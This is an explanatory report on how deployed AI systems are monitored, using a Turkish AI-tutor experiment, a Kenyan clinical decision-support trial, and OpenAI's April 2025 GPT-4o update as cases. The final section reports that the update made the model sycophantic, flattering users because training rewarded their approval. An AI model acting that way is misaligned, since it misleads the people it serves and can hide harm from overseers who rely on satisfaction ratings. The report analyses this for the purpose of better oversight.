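# Outcome measures, human judgements and usage statistics in the monitoring of AI systems

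## Outcomes, human judgements and usage statistics

Monitoring an AI system means collecting information about it once people are using it, so that whoever runs it can decide whether to keep it as it is, change it or withdraw it. Tests before release cannot settle this, because developers run most of them in controlled settings, real users do things that no test anticipates, and a language model may answer the same request differently from one time to the next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for measuring after release: to confirm that a system works reliably under real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs, and to notice the unexpected consequences of using it in a new setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

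The information comes in roughly three kinds. Suppose a school gives its pupils a mathematics tutoring program that runs on a language model. An *outcome measure* records the result the system is meant to produce or prevent, such as pupils' marks in an exam they sit without the program. A *human judgement* is a person's assessment of the system or its output, such as a pupil's answer to a survey question about how much she learned. A *usage statistic* measures how much people use the system, such as the number of messages per pupil per week. Usage statistics are the most common kind of *proxy*, a quantity that people track instead of the outcome because it is easier to obtain and should change with it.

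Some signals are easy to misclassify. A *complaint*, an unprompted report from a user or an affected person that something went wrong, is a human judgement. So is a *self-report*, a person's own estimate of an effect on themselves, even when it is a number, such as a pupil's estimate that the program saved her twenty minutes. Usage statistics include *engagement* (clicks, time spent, repeat visits) and counts of *tokens*, the units of text, roughly word fragments, that language models process and providers bill for. An *automated grader*, a model that scores another model's outputs, is a proxy for human judgement until someone checks it against people's verdicts. *Ground truth* is the correct answer or actual event against which someone checks a system's output. Many outcome measures depend on ground truth, but a system can match it without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a tutor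 could give the correct answer every time without helping any pupil learn.

A plausible ranking puts outcome measures first because they need the fewest assumptions. Human judgements come second because they depend on a competent and candid person, and proxies come third because their link to the outcome may fail without anyone noticing. No standard appears to fix this order. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that the field lacks monitoring standards of any sort. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and the rest mostly preprints and tool vendors' websites. Nine report the same lack of standards, and two address it. The ranking therefore needs testing, and in some cases a complaint has turned out to be better evidence than the official measurement.

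"Primary" has a different meaning in clinical trials than in the ranking, where outcome measures are the primary signal. A trial's *primary outcome* is the one the investigators name before they start, so that they cannot pick a flattering result afterwards. It may well be a questionnaire score or a laboratory value, which is a human judgement or a proxy in the vocabulary above.

### Other ways of sorting the same information

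Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories by what is being monitored. They based the categories on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers the quality of the system's output and its transparency to users. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and standards. Monitoring of large-scale impacts covers wide downstream effects, with the broad aim of determining whether the system promotes human flourishing.

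A single NIST category can include all three kinds of signal. For example, functionality monitoring of the school's tutor could use exam marks, a teacher's opinion of the explanations, or a count of how often pupils abandon a problem. These signals deserve quite different amounts of trust.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) sorts evidence into three layers by scope. The first, abstract knowledge, covers what a model can do in principle and comes mostly from benchmarks. The second, contextual knowledge, concerns what happened in one particular setting, and the third, systematic knowledge, concerns effects across many sites and over time. Schwartz and Waters are describing their own measurement programme, and the third layer is its selling point. Human judgements appear in more than one layer, with generic preference rankings in the first and users' preferences in a usability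 test in the second.

Naveed and colleagues list eleven *input signals*, the raw evidence that monitoring tools use. The table compares these signals with outcome measures, human judgements and usage statistics. A "feature" is an input value that a model uses to make its prediction, and an "agent" is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software.

| Input signal | What it contains | Nearest kind |
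|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth labels | Actual outcomes, for checking predictions | Outcome measure if the label records the result itself; human judgement if an annotator supplied it |
| Human feedback and annotations | Labels, ratings, comparisons of two outputs | Human judgement |
| User and business activity | Interactions and transactions | Usage statistic, though a sale may be the seller's outcome |
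| System telemetry | Response times, errors, computing load | No neat fit: an outcome for the engineers who keep the service running, a proxy for the user's benefit |
| Execution traces | Logs of an agent's steps and tool calls | No neat fit: they may show a finished task or mere activity |
| Feature vectors | Input values and their statistics | No neat fit: feature drift, which tools compute from them, is a proxy for lost accuracy |
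| Model predictions | Scores, probabilities, classes | No neat fit: a shift in them is a proxy for lost accuracy |
| Embeddings | Numerical representations of inputs or outputs | No neat fit: a shift in them is a proxy for changed content |
| Reference dataset | A snapshot of earlier data | None: it is the baseline for a comparison |
| Request/response pairs | Full prompts and the model's answers | None until a person or an automated grader scores them |
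| Reasoning traces | The model's written-out reasoning | None until a person or an automated grader scores them |

Three of the eleven items fit fairly naturally into a category and eight do not, because most of the list consists of records. A record is not evidence for anything in particular until someone computes a quantity from it and draws a conclusion. Whether that quantity is an outcome measure, a judgement or a proxy depends on the conclusion.

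*Feature drift* means that the inputs now reaching a model differ from the ones it learned from. For example, pupils using an AI tutor might start asking about geometry instead of fractions. Software can detect this change without having the correct answers. But the model may handle geometry well, and it may get worse at fractions even if the inputs stay the same. *Concept drift*, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers, usually matters more, but detecting it directly requires the right answers. Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift was among the most frequently monitored properties, but they found concept drift in only two sources.

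### A test for classifying a signal

The data alone do not determine whether something is an outcome measure, a human judgement or a usage statistic, so the classification has to start from what somebody wants to know. The test has three steps.

1. Name the decision that the signal is supposed to inform.
2. Name the result that the decision should serve, including whose result it is and by when.
3. Ask whether the signal is that result, someone's opinion of it, or something that ought to move with it.

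If the answer to the third question is none of these, the signal is not relevant to the decision until someone can argue for a connection. The second step is the easiest to skip. Almost any rising number will seem to answer "Is the tutor doing well?" because the question doesn't specify a result. Most numbers are not direct evidence for a more specific question, such as "Will these pupils solve equations on their own in June?"

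The same number can belong to a different class when the question changes. For the finance director of the company that sells the tutor, who must decide whether to keep it on the market, revenue is the result, or most of it, and so an outcome measure. For a head teacher deciding whether to renew the licence, the result is what pupils learn, and revenue is at best a proxy for that. Using it as a proxy assumes that customers keep paying for things that work. This is plausible, but pupils may also like a program that does their homework for them, and then revenue would no longer track learning.

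The rank of opinions can also change with the result being measured. If the school bought the program to make pupils less anxious about mathematics, the result is a state of mind, and a pupil's own report is about as close to it as anyone can get. For such results, outcome measures and human judgements are nearly the same. They remain quite different for a result such as the ability to solve an equation, because people can be wrong about what they are able to do.

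### The test applied to a mathematics tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which different kinds of signal gave conflicting results. The experiment involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. Their earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

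About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions each, which together made up some 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. In each session the teacher first reviewed a topic at the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems, and finally sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem had a conceptually similar partner among the practice problems. Only the practice period differed between groups:

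- The control classes had their course books and notes.
- The "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4.
- The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same model with fuller instructions. These contained the correct solutions and the mistakes pupils commonly make, and told the model to give hints and withhold the answer.

The school assigns pupils to its ordinary classes at random, so differences between the groups should come from the tools rather than the pupils. The practice and the exam both counted towards final grades, which gave pupils a reason to try at each. The researchers hired independent graders so that teachers' expectations would not affect the marks. Scores run from 0 to 1.

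| Group | Practice, with the tool | Pupils' own view | Exam, without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.284 on average | (comparison group) | 0.321 on average |
| GPT Base | 0.137 higher (+48%) | No sense of having done worse or learned less | 0.054 lower (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.361 higher (+127%) | Believed they had done significantly better | 0.004 lower (no detectable difference) |

The decision is whether a school should give pupils such a tool, and the result that matters is what pupils can do on their own. The exam measures that result, so it is the outcome measure. The survey answers are human judgements. The practice score is a proxy for this decision, because it indicates learning only if pupils who solve more problems with help go on to solve more without it. It is easily mistaken for an outcome measure because it is a mathematics mark from an independent grader. If the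 question were how much work an office gets done with a tool that will always be available, the assisted score would be the outcome measure.

Students using GPT Tutor scored higher than those using GPT Base both in practice and on the exam. Students using GPT Base also scored higher in practice than those with no AI, but they scored lower on the exam. Practice scores were therefore a good enough proxy for a school choosing between the two products, but they would have badly misled a school deciding whether to buy GPT Base, the plain chatbot.

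Pupils' own judgements did little to correct the error. Those with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had learned more, although their exam results did not show it. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, adds that even high achievers were too optimistic, whereas teachers tended to worry too much and dismiss the tools' advantages. Opinions of the tools therefore depend heavily on whether one asks pupils or teachers.

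The researchers also kept every message that pupils sent. The most common message in the GPT Base classes was "What is the answer?" A usage statistic that only counted messages would have combined these with requests for an explanation, but someone reading the messages could see the difference.

GPT Base's errors give another clue to why the practice score was misleading. When the researchers asked it that same question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. On problems where it made more errors of logic, its users' practice scores fell steeply (by 0.448 as the error rate goes from zero to one), but their marks on the matching exam problems barely moved (0.029 lower, with a standard error of 0.040). This suggests that the wrong answers did not simply confuse the pupils. Arithmetic errors were associated with a somewhat larger drop in exam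 marks, though the evidence was statistically weak. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. For monitoring, this implies that the practice score largely reflected how good the chatbot was at the problem, and a better model would have raised it whether or not anyone learned more.

The estimate of 0.054 below the control group has a standard error of 0.022, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.10 below, so the harm could be slight or severe. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from roughly 0.03 below to 0.02 above, which rules out a large effect in either direction but not a small one. The exam also came at the end of the same session, so it directly measured what pupils could do that day but was only a proxy for what they would remember in June. Atagün reports in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* that the Organisation for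 Economic Co-operation and Development drew a similar distinction in 2026 between short-term gains in grades and lasting learning.

Results from one school don't show how AI tutors affect learning in general. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 334 university students who were preparing for an exam with money or similar incentives attached. They reached the favourable conclusion in their paper's title, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. The education site FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, not yet peer-reviewed, whose title, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, suggests the opposite. The effect probably depends on the tool's design and on the students. Practice scores are not a reliable measure of that effect, because in Turkey they rose sharply under both designs.

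### The properties on which signals differ

Outcomes are ranked above judgements, and judgements above proxies, mostly on the basis of *validity*, meaning whether the signal rises and falls with the result. Practice scores were not valid for one of the two comparisons above, and expert judgements can lack validity too. Schwartz and Waters point out that when reviewers label outputs as acceptable or not outside the conditions of real use, their labels may not predict what happens in real use.

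The order tends to reverse on several other properties. *Delay* is the time between what the system does and the arrival of the signal. The Turkish researchers could arrange an exam within the hour, but a school's ordinary exams come at the end of term, while a message count is available the same evening. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth among the main barriers to functionality monitoring. Correct labels for a live system are often late or expensive, and sometimes never arrive. Without them, there may be no reliable way to tell whether a language model's answer was right. Fifteen sources in Naveed and colleagues' review report this problem, and eight offer partial remedies, mainly proxies, whose own reliability is still an open question.

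A label can also be missing because somebody acted on the prediction. If a model predicts that a pump will fail and a crew replaces the pump, nobody will learn whether the prediction was correct. If the model is good, the labels will be missing in exactly the cases where it predicted a failure.

*Coverage* describes what share of the relevant cases a signal reaches and whether the missing cases differ from the rest. Usage logs cover all users but not non-users, and exam marks cover everyone who sat the exam. Human judgements are less complete. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy people to answer them, and complaints come only from people who know they can complain.

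Usage statistics are much less affected by *noise*, the variation that chance puts into a signal. With fifty classes, the Turkish experiment could estimate the harm only to within a factor of about ten. In an *A/B test*, an operator gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares the measurements. With a million users, such a test can detect a tiny change in messages per day. But the test is precise only about messages, and people find it hard to dispute a very exact number even when it measures the wrong thing.

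Cost is also a reason to favour usage statistics. Somebody has to write and mark an exam, while usage logs accumulate almost for free. Participants in the NIST workshops remarked that monitoring costs more when it needs a person in the loop and, separately, that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are already available.

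The remaining property is *ease of gaming*, meaning how easily someone can raise the signal without improving the result. A pupil can double a message count by typing nonsense, but it is much harder to raise a closed-book mark from an independent grader without learning any mathematics. Ease of gaming hardly matters while nobody gains from a high number, but it starts to matter when somebody sets a target. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target.

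An exam is still better evidence of learning than a message count, but an exam in June cannot help a school that must choose in January. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to decide which signal to act on.

How well monitoring handles these trade-offs in practice is mostly unknown, because few people have checked. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Nine is strikingly low given that the review included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that had evidence of real-world deployment.

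Some vendors cite adoption instead of an evaluation. Coralogix claims that over 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports having monitored more than 10 billion inferences (single runs of a model). Both figures are usage statistics, since the outcome that matters to a buyer is presumably that faults are found sooner and do less damage. Sentry does claim an outcome, 20–30% faster incident resolution, but Naveed and colleagues also list this among the claims that lack an evaluation. The evidence is weakest for generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images), where 33 of the 50 sources are the websites of monitoring tools.

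## An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, treats the whole range of everyday illness and often has no senior colleague to consult. AI Consult, a tool built into Penda's medical record software, gives these clinicians a second opinion from a language model. Physicians who read the clinicians' notes in 2025 found fewer errors when the clinicians had the tool, but a randomised trial in the same clinics showed no clear difference in how often treatment failed. Researchers often use expert ratings instead of patient outcomes because ratings are quicker to collect, and Penda is one of the few places where they have measured both.

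### How the tool works during a visit

The clinician types up the visit as usual. Whenever she moves on from an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Penda chose partly for its speed. The software also sends instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of mild and severe problems. The model replies in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert warns of a possible danger to the patient and opens in a window that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then keep her decision or change it, and if she changes it, the model checks the record again.

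In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (July 2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert pointed to his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

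### Physicians' ratings in 2025

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. That is the paper's headline count, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and the researchers came mostly from Penda and OpenAI.

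OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Errors in history-taking fell by 32% and errors in choosing tests by 10%. The raters were strict, and the paper's figures imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

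Two physicians independently rated about a quarter of these visits, and they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this makes any single rating unreliable, but over thousands of visits it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

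A preference that the raters share is a more serious problem, because blinding and averaging do not remove it. The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A rater cannot tell whether a clinician failed to ask about a symptom or asked and did not write it down. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) describes the same problem with eye-care plans that clinicians revised after AI advice. Busy clinicians often record only the next steps, and after seeing a comprehensive plan they may just write out what they already intended. Fuller notes probably do not explain all of the improvement at Penda, since raters also found fewer inappropriate medicines. However, a fuller note can make the same prescription look better justified.

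Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% and 19.1% in the models' ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger falls, because a language model had checked the notes as clinicians wrote them.

Penda's managers followed a single indicator, the share of visits in which the model's last answer on some part of the record was still red. They told each clinician how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed near 40% among those without it, whose records the software checked without showing them the results. The indicator matched physicians' ratings better for some parts of the record than for others. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended red and 34% where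 it ended green, but for the choice of tests, the error rate did not differ detectably between red and green.

Of the 57 clinicians who had the tool, 36 answered a survey. All 36 said that the tool improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial.

The patients' answers were less clear. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and about 39% responded. Of these, 3.8% in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Patients returned for unplanned visits about equally often in both groups. The researchers also counted how many patients sought care outside Penda, but this may not reliably indicate failed treatment. Patients who had received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate went elsewhere less often (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones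 (12.3%). Some may have been content because they left with the medicine they wanted.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI Consult group. That is too few to compare the groups, but each report describes a case in detail. One concerned an infant with low blood oxygen who died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Red alerts did not always appear on the screen at that early stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these. The clinic can use a report like this to identify a specific fault to check, which it cannot do with an average error rating.

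### The randomised trial of 2026

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. The trial was *cluster-randomised*, meaning that the researchers randomised clinicians, each with a cluster of patients, rather than individual patients. They did this because a clinician who had learned from the tool could not easily set that knowledge aside when treating patients in the other group. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics saw 9,691 patients. Of these officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not.

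The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and adverse events ranging from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription to death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues obtained an odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. For events this rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so the best estimate is 23% fewer failures with the tool, with an interval from 45% fewer to 8% more. The "23% decrease" that NPR reported is this adjusted figure. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool. This can happen because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088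 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of the tool, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it.

Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. They did not know whether the clinician had used AI, according to *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times as high for completeness (1.24 to 2.27).

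Prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics in the AI Consult group and 79% in the control group. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, but the interval from 0.48 to 1.55 is compatible with a sizeable change in either direction. For incorrect antimalarial prescriptions, the odds ratio was 0.76, with a very wide interval (0.17 to 3.43) because only 59 patients received an antimalarial. An analysis that the researchers added afterwards found that antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool. Patients, who never saw the tool, were equally satisfied in both groups, with a median score of 4 out of 5 among the 826 who answered.

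The same six physicians reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the clinician's choice to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Safety reviews can give very different results depending on who does them. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and judged no answer unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using that version. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would almost always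 contain at least one, so the two teams probably had different standards for harm.

### Which measures are outcomes

If Penda is deciding whether to keep the tool, and the result that matters is its patients' health in the weeks after a visit, the measures in the two studies fall into the following kinds.

| Measure | Study | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital admission | 2026 | Outcome measure, although a doctor decides on admission |
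| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2026 | Outcome measure that contains human judgement |
| Not feeling better after eight days | 2025 | Self-report, and close to the outcome where the illness consists of symptoms |
| Physicians' ratings of notes | Both | Human judgement |
| Physicians' review of red alerts | 2026 | Human judgement of the advice, not of the patient's health |
| Clinicians' survey; patients' satisfaction | 2025; 2026 | Human judgement |
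| Staff safety reports | 2025 | Human judgement (complaints) |
| Automated graders' ratings | 2025 | Proxy for human judgement, partly checked against it |
| Visits left with a red alert | 2025 | Proxy |
| Unplanned visits; care sought elsewhere | 2025 | Proxy, misleading in the second case |
| Prescribing, diagnosis and referral rates | 2026 | Proxy; physicians' judgement where the rate counts "correct" treatment |
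| Length of notes and visits | 2025; visits in both | Proxy for thoroughness |
| Spending on antibiotics and on the model | 2026 | Outcome measure for the budget, not for health |

Treatment failure is hard to classify because it combines different kinds of events. A patient's death is a fact, but whether a diagnosis was "missed" or a prescription "inappropriate" is an opinion about care, much like a rating of the notes. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two of the six physicians then decided independently whether each reported event met the criteria and whether it was related to the original illness. A third settled any disagreements they could not resolve by discussion. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

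This procedure protects against favouritism, but random mistakes in adjudication would still bring the two groups' failure rates closer together and make a real benefit harder to see. The physicians also reviewed only reported events, so they would probably never have seen an error that caused no trouble within two weeks.

Leaving out human judgement may be worse. For *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers in England first looked for ground truth in coded patient records. Doctors changed patients' medicines within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. Because the codes didn't reliably separate the two groups, an experienced clinician judged every case. In the Kenyan trial, the measure that needs least judgement is death or hospital admission, which affected 14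 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The interval for its odds ratio, 0.30 to 1.94, is too wide to show whether the tool made these outcomes more or less likely.

### Why better ratings did not bring a clear benefit

Low statistical power could explain the whole discrepancy. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They attribute its limited precision partly to fewer failures than they had expected, but the control group's rate was the 2% they had assumed, and it was the halving that was optimistic. If failures fell by 13%, in line with treatment errors in the 2025 study, the odds ratio would be about 0.87. The trial's interval easily includes that value, but it also includes 1, which means no effect. The trial therefore cannot distinguish a benefit in proportion to the ratings from no benefit. By one of the researchers' estimates,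 a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a modest benefit. The trial does make a halving unlikely, although the interval in one secondary analysis just reaches it.

Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, emphasises in the University of Birmingham release that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment. The 2025 figures fit this well. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the phone a week later were not feeling better. Most of those errors evidently did no harm that a patient would notice within a week. Neither study rules out this explanation, which is probably a large part of the answer.

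Two weeks may also be too short to show a benefit, since finding an infant's heart defect or an adult's high blood pressure can prevent harm years later. But the trial found no improvement in some of the steps needed for a later benefit. Clinicians newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Of those newly diagnosed, 23 of 132 started treatment in the AI Consult group and 36 of 153 in the control group. A longer follow-up might still reveal benefits from rarer diagnoses, but probably not from greater detection of hypertension.

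The remaining possibility is that the ratings measure something with little effect on health. The best evidence for this comes from a study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026). Community health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician on site then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

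Laboratory results supported the physicians on site. The model's feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They detected no more cases of the three conditions. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues point out that a reviewer who reads only the record can judge whether it is consistent, but cannot know what the clinician missed or left out. The Nigerian study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its workers, prompt and clinics all differed from Penda's. It contains no health outcomes because nobody acted on the health workers' plans.

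At Penda, prescribing rates barely changed and clinicians made only partial use of red alerts, which also suggests that notes improved more than care did. The favourable adjusted estimate is weak evidence against this. Clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side and may have shared what they learned. Sharing would shrink both the measured benefit and the difference in ratings, so it does not explain why the two disagree.

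Expert ratings of notes are therefore reasonable evidence that a clinician's recorded reasoning improved, but they have not been validated as a proxy for patient recovery. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which measures that clearly reflect the model's contribution tend to have less clinical meaning, while outcomes such as mortality have many causes besides the model.

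### What the results could justify

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI Consult "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days" and that any benefit is probably modest. They also see strong evidence of better documentation and care, and expect such improvements to help patients eventually if the usual assumptions about quality of care hold. Bilal Mateen, a senior author and chief AI officer of PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

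A clinic network could justify keeping the tool, but it could not honestly tell patients that they will recover sooner. The model costs about $0.04 per patient, the physicians' ratings improved, patients were no less satisfied, and there was no sign of serious harm in the trial. The saving on antibiotics may exceed the cost of the model, though not necessarily the cost of building and maintaining the software. The network should also monitor the length of visits, because the median visit took more than three minutes longer with the tool in the 2025 study, although it took 11 minutes in both groups in the trial.

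The missing outcome matters more to a funder, who has to compare the tool with other ways of improving health. If the best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, the model itself costs about $8 for each failure avoided, which would be very cheap. If the true effect is zero, the money pays only for better notes. A funder could reasonably decline to pay for a wide rollout on health grounds and instead pay for a larger trial, perhaps in clinics with weaker care than Penda's. Mateen told NPR that he is working to introduce the tool globally, a plan that relies more on its low cost and apparent safety than on the outcome data.

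A regulator would mainly care about harm and the maker's claims. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the product fell outside its remit. A regulator with authority over such tools could defensibly permit this one as advice to clinicians who keep the final decision, while refusing any claim that it reduces treatment failure. It could not treat the trial as proof of safety against rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference does not establish equal safety, and the interval for death or hospital admission includes nearly a doubling of the odds. As conditions of approval, the regulator could sensibly require continued incident reporting and a new review whenever Penda replaces GPT-4o, the only model the trial tested.

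## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

Unlike the researchers in Kenya, OpenAI could not compare people's ratings with outcomes in April 2025, when it was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update beforehand liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It started to withdraw it four days after the release began because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear even when they needed criticism or correction.

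Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from two accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a post-mortem dated 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymous. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

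### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI adjusts its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals* with different weights, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user ratings probably made the shift worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter internal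 diagnosis, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to each reward signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

It is also unclear how new the practice was. Willison (2025), in his note on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, describes training on thumbs data as a general practice, so perhaps only the separate reward signal was new.

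### The evidence before the launch

OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update to everyone who used ChatGPT. Roughly, the aim should have been for people to get real help with what they came for and not be harmed by acting on the answers. The table classifies the evidence by that standard.

| Signal | What OpenAI learned | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality) | Generally good results | Proxy for usefulness |
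| Safety evaluations | One of the highest-scoring candidates | Proxy for harm, mostly harm by malicious users |
| Thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences in an A/B test | Users liked the update | Human judgement |
| Usage patterns in the same A/B test | Users were more likely to return daily | Usage statistic |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | The model felt slightly off | Human judgement |

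None of these is an outcome measure. Even a coding evaluation with ground truth does not show that a user got a program working. OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness. Its safety evaluations, which included questions about suicide and health, assessed what the model wrote, not what happened to people who read it.

OpenAI also had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such an evaluation in 2022. Even that would have been only a proxy for harm, because it measures how much a model flatters people and not how the flattery affects them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological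 distress. A user harmed by the flattery could therefore have counted in the A/B test as a satisfied user who came back every day.

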